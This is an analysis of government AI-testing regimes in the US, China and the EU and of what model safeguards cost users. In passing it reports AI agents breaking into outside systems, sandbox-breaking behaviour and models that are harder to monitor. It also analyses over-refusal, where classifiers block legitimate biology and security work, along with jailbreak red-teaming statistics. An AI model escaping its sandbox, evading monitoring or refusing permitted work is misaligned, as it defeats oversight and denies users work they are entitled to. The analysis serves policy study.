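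The secrecy makes later launches hard to assess. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, before the framework was ready, so any review could only have been informal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, exactly 30 days after the government's meeting with the companies. The timing fits a full review but doesn't prove one, and OpenAI attributed the delay to its own tests and its Preparedness Framework. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first. The order's trusted-partner stage could explain the restriction, but so could a shortage of computing power or Google's own caution.

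Companies do not have to disclose whether they took part in the framework, so public launch dates cannot show whether any of these three models went through it or how long a review took. The interventions over Fable and GPT-5.6 came before the framework existed, so they show what officials did without a settled procedure. A published procedure might produce shorter delays or fewer surprises.

### The White House accord

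On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the four layers of oversight that they promised:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
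- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings

The accord is broader than the June order, covering biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks. Companies also promise to make sure their models do not accidentally break into other systems, as several had done that summer. The controls apply during training too, so a company that kept its promise would check models before release and while its own staff were using them.

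| | CAISI agreements, May | June order and August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber | Cyber, biological, chemical, and unintended break-ins |
| Who tests or checks | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | The NSA and other agencies | The company, and an outside auditor or evaluator |
| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | During training and deployment |
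| After a bad result | The company decides | The order does not specify | The company's internal team and board committee see that it fixes the problem |

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open turning its measures into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different depth. The chief executive of Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, attended the meeting but did not sign.

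An auditor under the accord cannot stop a release. If it reported that a model's safeguards did not work, the company's own board committee would be responsible for getting them fixed. The accord also left the government's existing powers in place, so a company could comply with all four layers and still receive an export-control order like the one that took Fable off the market.

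## What existing requirements in China and the European Union have done

China and the European Union both legally require testing, but China has published a pass mark, while the EU lets each developer set its own. One might therefore expect China's rules to measurably change what models say, whereas a developer in the EU could comply without changing a release.

### China's pass mark

China's Interim Measures of 2023 cover public AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, manages the registries.

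*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the details of the test. It took effect on 1 November 2025, but companies had plenty of notice because it grew out of technical guidance from February 2024. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and other developers that must meet the standard helped draft it.

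The assessor prepares banks of questions, updates them at least once a month, and tests the model on random samples:

| What the assessor checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

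The 90% mark applies to what the model writes before any other program has processed it, so a company can't reach it by filtering the output. China also requires companies to filter their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

### What the Chinese test looks for

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism and pornography. Another nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include leaking trade secrets, defaming people and giving unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

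The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others.

questions on core values and discrimination = 17 × 50 = 850

questions on the other risks = 14 × 20 = 280

So about three-quarters of the questions with a fixed subject deal with political values, social order and discrimination. The assessor can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

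None of the 31 categories is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks. An assessor could put a question about nerve gas under terrorism or national security, but would record only whether the answer contained forbidden content. The test does not measure how much the model would help a novice or what it could do with its safeguards off, so a model that could break into a bank's network might pass easily. The test also relies on prepared questions and does not require anyone to spend days looking for a new jailbreak.

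A pass mark of 90% would also be far too low for catastrophic risks, since it allows 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. A company can tolerate some failures involving insults or political slogans because it also has to monitor what users type and suspend those who persist, but a single good set of instructions for making a pathogen could cause a disaster.

Some Chinese experts want a different kind of test. The World Internet Conference report, led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, recommends dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends setting thresholds in advance. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, three of the companies that helped draft the standard. The report does not represent the views of those companies or the government, but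 it suggests that the standard's narrow focus is not due to a lack of people in China who know about the other dangers.

### A limit on refusals

China's standard is unusual in treating over-refusal as a failure. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, but the main text requires that "all other questions shall be answered". A model that refused everything would therefore fail on the permitted questions, despite scoring perfectly on the forbidden ones.

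The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, and subjects such as gender and health. This makes it harder for a company to stay out of trouble by blocking every question that mentions Chinese politics. In a sample of 300, the model may refuse no more than 15.

Because the sample is small, chance has some effect on the result. A model that refuses 4% of all permitted questions should pass but would fail about 15% of the time, and one that refuses 7% would pass about 10% of the time. The choice of questions probably matters more, because a company that writes its own question bank can fill it with easy ones.

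The 5% limit is also not compulsory. It appears in an appendix marked "for reference", and the T in the standard's number, GB/T 45654, means that the standard is recommended. Companies still have good reason to follow the standard, because it supports the filing process. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. The standard recommends that a company organise a new in-house assessment after an important update.

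A model can satisfy both limits and still tell users very little. Under the standard, answers should fit common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". An answer that described a protest but left out the deaths would not be a refusal, and the assessor might well accept it. Counting only refusals therefore underestimates how much the rules change what Chinese users learn.

### How much the test changes in China

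When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, it refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Chinese law restricted political content online long before chatbots existed, so a company would have censored this subject even without a question bank. Refusing such questions helps a model pass the test, but the test's own effect includes only changes beyond what the older restrictions would have caused.

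A comparison between Chinese and American models would measure the two together, along with differences in training data. Researchers could separate them better by testing the same model before and after its company prepared for filing. They could also compare a Chinese company's chatbot with the downloaded, open-weight version of the same model. If the chatbot refuses a question and the downloaded model answers it, the company's filters are responsible. If both refuse, training is the more likely cause. The standard also covers training, so some of its influence may reach users in countries that have not adopted it.

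The interviews by Ren and colleagues provide more direct evidence that official lists shape testers' work, but they don't show how much the chatbots changed afterwards.

The sampling itself shouldn't delay a launch by much. At one minute per item, one reviewer could check the 1,600 sampled answers in the table in about 27 hours. The standard also includes a manual check of at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, which would take at least 67 hours per type at the same rate.

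time for a text-only model = (1,600 + 4,000) × 1 minute ≈ 93 hours

Three people could do that in about a week, so if a Chinese launch is delayed by months, the company probably spent the time fixing failures, assembling records or waiting for officials.

Apple is withholding its new assistant, Siri AI, from China while it "works through regulatory requirements", according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. The assessment and filing may be among those requirements, but Apple has not said which ones are delaying the release.

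### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the AI Act sets no score that a model must reach in adversarial tests, but the code of practice places some limits on companies that sign it. Signatories must examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These are much closer to catastrophic risk than the subjects on the Chinese list. Signatories must also write their own measurable criteria for acceptable risk in advance and deploy a model only if it meets them.

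Suppose one company accepts up to 10 percentage points of uplift to a novice making a weapon, and another accepts up to 30. Both build models that provide 20 points. The first has to add safeguards and test again, while the second can release its model as it is. Both have followed their own criteria, and the Commission would have to argue that the second company's criteria were too lax.

The code also requires outside evaluators, with the two exceptions described earlier. The exception for a model that is "similarly safe" to another requires comparing the two models' benchmark scores and details such as architecture. A company usually has that information only about its own models, so this exception will mostly help companies that are upgrading an existing model. The other exception, for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator, could matter more for a new flagship model, especially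 if few outsiders have the skills to test it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. These four companies still have to comply with Article 55 for any covered model they offer in the EU.

The public may never see the reports that signatories send the Commission's AI Office before release. Signatories have to publish a summary only if the model might be riskier than comparable ones already available in the EU, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. If a company added a safeguard because of a European test, outsiders might not find out.

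### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

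The Commission's first step was to send formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates to 29 August and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates to 24 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies about safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies, so the number that had to answer questions about their testing may be much smaller.

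The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission itself can evaluate a model.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, a step it had not previously raised in connection with specific incidents.

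Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Act is less strict, because it lets a developer reduce the risk and then release the model. OpenAI did roughly that with GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical in cybersecurity.

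The summer's break-ins soon dominated the Commission's work. OpenAI and Anthropic had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). On 6 November it sent both companies a second set of questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices since (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

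Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as investigating both companies. Virkkunen was more cautious on 9 November, telling Portuguese journalists that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). All the companies had answered the first requests, and the AI Office was still analysing their replies.

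Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but she said it still lacked a complete picture, partly because companies do not always know what their agents are doing. A reporting requirement therefore misses incidents that developers don't notice.

The Commission may not have the legal power to act on the break-ins. Constantin writes that lawyers told the press the Act's research exemption covers testing. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack, was publicly released days before the break-in. If that model was on the EU market, the Commission could argue that the Act's duties on security and incidents already applied to it. It would be harder to apply the Act to the prototype that did most of the damage. The Commission has declined to say which model versions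 are available in the EU, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Products that reach Europe late

Europeans wait longer for some AI products. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) lists three that had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU by October: Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots assistant. It attributes the delays to European laws on AI, data protection and competition between platforms, but does not specify how much each contributed.

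iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá* reports that Apple has withheld Siri AI from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU but offers it there on Macs. Article 55 is probably not the reason, because its testing duty applies to the underlying model whatever device it runs on, and so should have kept the assistant off the Mac too. Apple blames a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to give rival assistants access to the same phone functions as Siri. It argues that this would let other companies' AI systems read messages, make purchases and open files without enough supervision.

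Commission officials reply that the law doesn't forbid Siri AI and that Apple alone decided to withhold it. Mark Gurman, a journalist who covers the company, thinks Apple is using the delay to turn frustrated customers against the EU's rules, according to SMARTmania's *Na Siri AI si uživatelé v Evropě počkají nekonečně dlouho*. Even if he is right, the dispute is about competition law.

In 2024, Apple delayed an earlier set of AI features in the EU by about five months. Article 55 did not apply until August 2025, so it can't have required Apple to wait. Privacy law is another likely cause of late launches in general. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports research that links privacy law to the slower arrival of language models.

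The cause is less clear for Muse and dots. Meta has not signed the code, so it has to find another way to show that it complies with Article 55, which could take time. Meta has also said it delayed its Muse model for safety reasons, but that doesn't explain why Americans got the product first. OpenAI has signed the code, so uncertainty about how to comply is a weaker explanation for dots.

If European businesses can already buy access to the models behind these assistants, the testing duty is not keeping the assistants out.

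Anthropic's strongest model also reached Europe late, as *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 10 September. American policy explains the delay better than European law does, because when Mythos 5 returned after June's export controls, it was at first available only to selected American organisations. Anthropic's own caution about who should have the model would also have slowed its arrival.

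### Why Europe's effect is hard to see

None of these cases is good evidence that Article 55 delayed a model or kept it out of Europe. This fits the expectation that requiring developers to test against their own criteria has little visible effect on what they release. But comparing releases in Europe with those elsewhere would miss the law's effect if a company added a safeguard to satisfy the AI Office and then sold the same version everywhere.

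The recent start of enforcement also limits what anyone can conclude. The Commission could not fine anyone during Article 55's first year, and Mätzler remembers the AI Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. A company that intended to do the minimum had little reason to change its plans before August 2026, and only a few flagship models have been released since.

A state pass mark gives researchers something definite to measure and rewards companies for making models refuse certain questions. But failing the test in China is so serious because of the government's wider power over speech. A European pass mark for help with pathogens would not be backed by decades of censorship, so it might have a weaker effect on companies than the Chinese one. It could also have a larger effect on safety, because it would measure the dangerous ability itself.

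The EU could make its existing duty more demanding without copying China. In November, three civil society groups and several researchers asked European leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers claim about their computing power and test results. Uuk reports their complaint that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. The Commission is already working on secure environments for testing the most advanced models, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support that work. Official tests could reveal that a developer's results were wrong. But to stop a release because of those tests, the Commission would have to decide how much risk is too much, a decision the code leaves to the companies.

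## What safeguards and delays cost users

A government deciding how much risk to accept from AI models should consider what users lose when developers reduce that risk. A filter sometimes refuses a legitimate request, and running it takes computing power and time. A model may lack useful knowledge if its developer removed dangerous text from the training data. While a company holds a model back, people outside the company get none of its benefits. Anthropic has measured refusals and computing use in some detail, but there is much less evidence on lost knowledge and delayed benefits.

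### Extra refusals and computing

Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested an early version of Anthropic's filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote lists of permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model produced example requests and answers on those subjects, which the team used to train two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

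The team's prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. An improved version, focused on chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, while the model alone refused 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. This is a rough estimate because it represents only 19 extra refusals. The improved version also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

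A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version of the filter that needs much less computing. A simple check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange, and a full classifier examines only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the total. The team ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anyone. It flagged 0.05% of requests and used 3.5% as much computing as their version of the older filter. If the older filter still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1%.

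possible added cost = 3.5% × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

The new design accounts for only part of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older filter with their own settings, it refused only 0.073% of real requests. Two other designs they tried each refused slightly less than 0.04%, but one needed about 8 times as much computing as the final system and the other about 43 times as much. The final system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not cyberattacks. Anthropic staff wrote both papers.

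Neither paper's computing figure measures how long users wait. A classifier that checks the answer as it appears lets the user start reading immediately, so the longer delay probably comes after a block, when the user has to rephrase the request or another model has to answer it.

### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

As with reviews of whole models, when harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. It would block 990 harmful requests and about 40,000 harmless ones.

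harmful requests blocked = 99% × 1,000 = 990

legitimate requests blocked = 0.4% × 9,999,000 ≈ 40,000

share of blocks that are mistakes = 40,000 / 40,990 ≈ 98%

A narrower filter that still catches 99% of the harmful requests would do much better:

| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Number blocked by mistake | Harmful requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | about 40,000 | 990 | 98% |
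| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 990 | 83% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 990 | 50% |

The 0.05% row is close to the rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported, although their figure includes correct blocks. Even at that rate, about five in six blocks would be mistakes.

The filter may still be worth having. If each mistaken block costs a user $1 of lost time, the widest filter in the table costs users $40,000. That is justified if each harmful request it stops would have caused more than about $40 of expected harm. Help with a pathogen could easily cause that much, but a crude poem would not.

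Narrowing a filter may also let more harmful requests through. If the 0.05% filter caught only 90% of them, it would spare 35,000 legitimate requests but miss 100 harmful ones instead of 10. Whether users should want that trade depends on how much harm the extra 90 requests could do.

Mistaken blocks can also affect some users much more often than the average. Suppose 1% of the legitimate requests, about 100,000, concern biology, and all the mistaken blocks are among them. The widest filter would then block 40% of legitimate biology requests, while someone who only writes software might never notice the filter.

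*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article that collects results from independent evaluators, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways. In the first, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable's filter blocked. In the second, every blocked request counted as a failure. Fable's overall score was barely lower under the second method, at 74.92% instead of 75.14%, but on a set of graduate-level science questions its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

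### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic intended many of Fable's blocks on harmless requests. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that it considers probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. The classifier that Anthropic added after the government's June order flagged even more ordinary coding and debugging.

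Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a launch figure of less than 5% of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests in the classifier paper, because one session may contain many requests. If a typical session had 20 requests, blocks fell randomly among them, and 5% of sessions had at least one block, about 0.26% of requests would be blocked.

Evaluators triggered the filter more often than that. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, found that Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place on roughly 8% of tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long computer tasks, the figure was about 35%. These benchmarks contain more difficult science and programming than most people's daily use, so their rates are probably too high for an average customer, though they may be about right for a researcher.

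Tests for over-refusal often use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. They can detect a model that reacts to alarming words, but they don't measure how much work a user loses when the filter interrupts a long task. The results on Agents' Last Exam give some idea of that loss. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. Those tasks may have been harder, so the filter did not necessarily cause the whole difference.

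The September upgrade allows a better comparison because Anthropic tested the same model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the public version, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8% on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, scored 60.9%. The public safeguards therefore lowered the score by about 5 points. For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points on a science benchmark, 74.6% against 75.3%. The two tests are too different to show that the loss shrank, but each suggests that users doing general technical work keep most of the model's ability.

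Individual blocks can still be irritating. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes Fable 5.1 treating a request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk, even though it had set up the cloud account itself. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user did not write can cause a block. After a block in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before answering, including biology requests, to make attacks on the filter more expensive.

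Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. In August, it reduced biology blocks by about 85%. In September, Fable 5.1 interrupted Claude Code users about 60% less often over cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reduced blocks further in November, by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If the two cybersecurity figures were comparable, about 16% of the original blocks would remain.

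remaining cybersecurity blocks = 40% × 40% = 16%

All of these figures come from Anthropic, and they measure slightly different things. They are also only reductions, so users cannot work out from them how often the current filter still blocks legitimate work.

### Biologists and security researchers

Part of the September improvement came from a policy change by Anthropic, which began allowing Fable to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write programs that exploit them. This helps companies check their own code. But a security team with hundreds of suspected flaws may need to know which ones an attacker could use, and the most convincing proof is a working exploit. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, need the blocked abilities for most of their work.

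Biologists lost more at Fable's launch, when Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that safe and dangerous research can involve the same steps. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

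The August update mainly helped patients, students and doctors, who could again ask about laboratory results or symptoms. Fable still redirected questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic advised against using Fable for professional biology. Results from Mythos 5.1, the restricted version, suggest what researchers were missing. It designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many drugs, and nearly 50% of its designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical.

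The danger that safeguards address is also real. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes a user affiliated with a military research institute who asked Claude for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Claude refused, and the user then tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which conceal a user's location. If the filter had allowed every plausible research request, Claude would probably have helped with this one.

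### Access programmes and the people they leave out

Developers' main remedy is to check who the user is and relax the filter for those they trust. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
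| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations only, with the US government helping to review applications | None |

The programme should remove most of the burden for an established security team, and a two-day wait is a minor delay. It helps others less. People on the free plan cannot join. A freelance penetration tester applying as an individual can get only Defense access, which does not cover penetration testing. A small firm can apply for Red Team access, but it may need to have existed for at least a year and employ two testers with recognised certificates, unless it can prove its skill another way, such as recent credit for reporting a flaw. Even an approved firm needs separate permission to use the model for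 its clients.

Access also depended on location. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, Anthropic offered it only to a set of American organisations while it worked with the US government to expand access. Biologists also waited longer than security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme, but most biologists and chemists would remain limited to Opus models for now. Organisations doing biomedical research could apply by November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

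Opponents of a veto worry about officials choosing who gets early access, but Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now hold some of that power over defenders. Anthropic reduces the risk of favouritism by publishing its criteria and letting rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it also sells its own security products.

Some people can benefit from Claude Mythos 5 without qualifying for direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a product that scans a company's code with the model and suggests repairs. Customers get the finished results rather than direct access, which gives them less opportunity to misuse the model. But the product requires a business subscription. For volunteers who maintain free software, Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million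 in credits for organisations working on open-source security.

Identity checks are also a limited safeguard. The user who asked about chikungunya apparently worked at a real research institute, so a programme that admitted anyone with a suitable employer might have accepted that person. Its staff would still need to ask about the work and monitor how people use the model. Anthropic therefore generally requires participants to let it keep their data, which some companies may not accept.

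### Knowledge left out of training

A developer can avoid interrupting users by never teaching the model the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing biology text that could help with either medicine or weapons, then training open-weight models on the rest. The filtered models scored poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats but kept their general abilities. They resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of further training.

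That is encouraging for most users, but a test of general ability could easily miss what specialists lose. If 1% of the test's questions concern virology, and filtering reduces a model's score on those questions from 80% to 30% without changing its other scores, its overall score falls by only half a percentage point.

fall in the overall score = 1% × 50 points = 0.5 points

A virologist would find the model nearly useless, while the overall result would look like ordinary variation between tests.

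Removing biological data from training can do more harm to models built for biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. A scientist designing a vaccine against one of the missing viruses can expect less help from either model. Training Evo 2 further on the missing genomes improves some of the abilities that filtering was meant to limit, but nobody knows how well it would have performed with that data from the start, so the loss to vaccine research has not been measured.

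The same paper describes a method that might reduce this drawback. During training, the developer concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model and then deletes that part before public release. The developer could give trusted users the complete version without training a second model for them, which ordinary filtering would require.

Filtering training data may not replace classifiers. A model that never learned something dangerous may still be able to use it if a user pastes it into the conversation or the model finds it online. A developer worried about that would need a classifier as well, and users would face the drawbacks of both. Filtering mistakes also take longer to correct. Anthropic rewrote Fable's biology classifier in several weeks, whereas restoring text that a developer wrongly removed generally requires more training.

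### Benefits postponed

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could use it to find flaws while everyone else waited. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that the model had identified thousands of vulnerabilities by the time Anthropic offered it to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. Many people outside the programme will have benefited too, since fixing widely used software protects everyone who installs the update.

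A company that found a flaw two months late lost two months of protection, but that mattered only if an attacker could have found the flaw in the meantime, so the number of flaws does not measure the harm from the delay. Attackers couldn't use Mythos either, unless they got unauthorised access, so the delay probably did the most harm where they already had other ways to find flaws.

Some costs of waiting are easier to calculate. The public waited 13 days for OpenAI's Terra, which roughly matched GPT-5.5 at half the price. A business that spent $10,000 a month on GPT-5.5 and would have switched immediately missed about $2,200 in savings.

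cost of waiting = $5,000 saving per month × 13/30 ≈ $2,200

A developer can often shorten a delay by accepting more refusals. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it could not release Mythos-level abilities widely without strong and precise safeguards, which no developer was known to have. It released Fable anyway, with strong but imprecise safeguards. Anthropic says that waiting for a better biology filter would have kept the model from users for weeks or months.

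That was probably a good trade even for biologists. They would have used Opus for biology in either case, and under the broad filter they could at least use Fable for other work. They were worse off only compared with a release that had no biology filter, or a better one. A fair estimate of a safeguard's harm to users therefore has to be based on what the developer would have done without it.

### How much of the cost comes from testing

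Anthropic would have imposed many of these refusals and delays even if testing were not mandatory, so they can't all be attributed to the requirement. Fable's classifiers also block attempts to copy the model through distillation. Anthropic considers distillation a safety risk, but it is also a commercial threat, so the filter would probably exist without any testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of frontier models to do adversarial testing, but it did not specify how wide Fable's safety margin had to be.

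After export controls led Anthropic to suspend the model, the company built a classifier in response to Amazon's findings and added it in June. Testing and official pressure together increased the burden on users, and the safety benefit was doubtful.

Testing can also reduce the burden on users. Anthropic could safely send blocked biology questions to Opus 5 only because it had reason to think Opus was less dangerous. When it narrowed Fable's biology filter in August, it first checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. Without that check, it would have had to keep the wide filter or use the narrower one without knowing whether it worked. And if a capability evaluation shows convincingly that a model can't help with weapons, the developer doesn't need a weapons filter at all. In the earlier example, that would spare users up to 40,000 mistaken blocks in every 10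 million requests.

Whether a requirement has this effect depends on what the developer has to measure. If officials look only at how many harmful requests get through, the safest choice for a company is to block too much, and most of the requests it wrongly refuses will come from biologists and security researchers. China's standard counters that incentive by recommending a limit on refusals. A similar limit for frontier models would need separate figures for biology and security work, because an average across all users would hide most of the mistakes.

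## The conditions under which testing does its job

When Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology filter in August, it relied on a test showing that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. Such a test can mislead a developer if the testers made too few attempts, or if the model behaves differently after release. Even a correct result is of little use if it arrives after the launch or goes to someone who can't act on it.

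### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a model has a flaw, and other people can usually repeat it, but a failed attack proves much less. If testers make 100 independent attempts to get a forbidden answer, and each has a 3% chance of succeeding, all 100 will fail about 5% of the time.

chance of no success in 100 attempts = (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If 100 adversarial attempts all fail, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

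The bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. If each hour counts as one independent attempt, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 3 successes per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who together spent 10,000 hours on the model after its launch might find as many as 30.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. Testers may learn little more from a hundred variations on one idea than from ten. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, whereas the rule of three assumes a fixed success rate. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that testing before release cannot reveal every way a model will fail, and that rephrasing a harmful request can sometimes get past safety training.

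Testers with deeper access to a language model need fewer attempts to measure how often it gives a rare answer. The model picks each word according to probabilities, and testers who can see them can estimate how often the answer would appear without waiting for it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ways that deeper access makes results more accurate. But the estimate applies only to requests the testers thought to try.

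### When the test differs from real use

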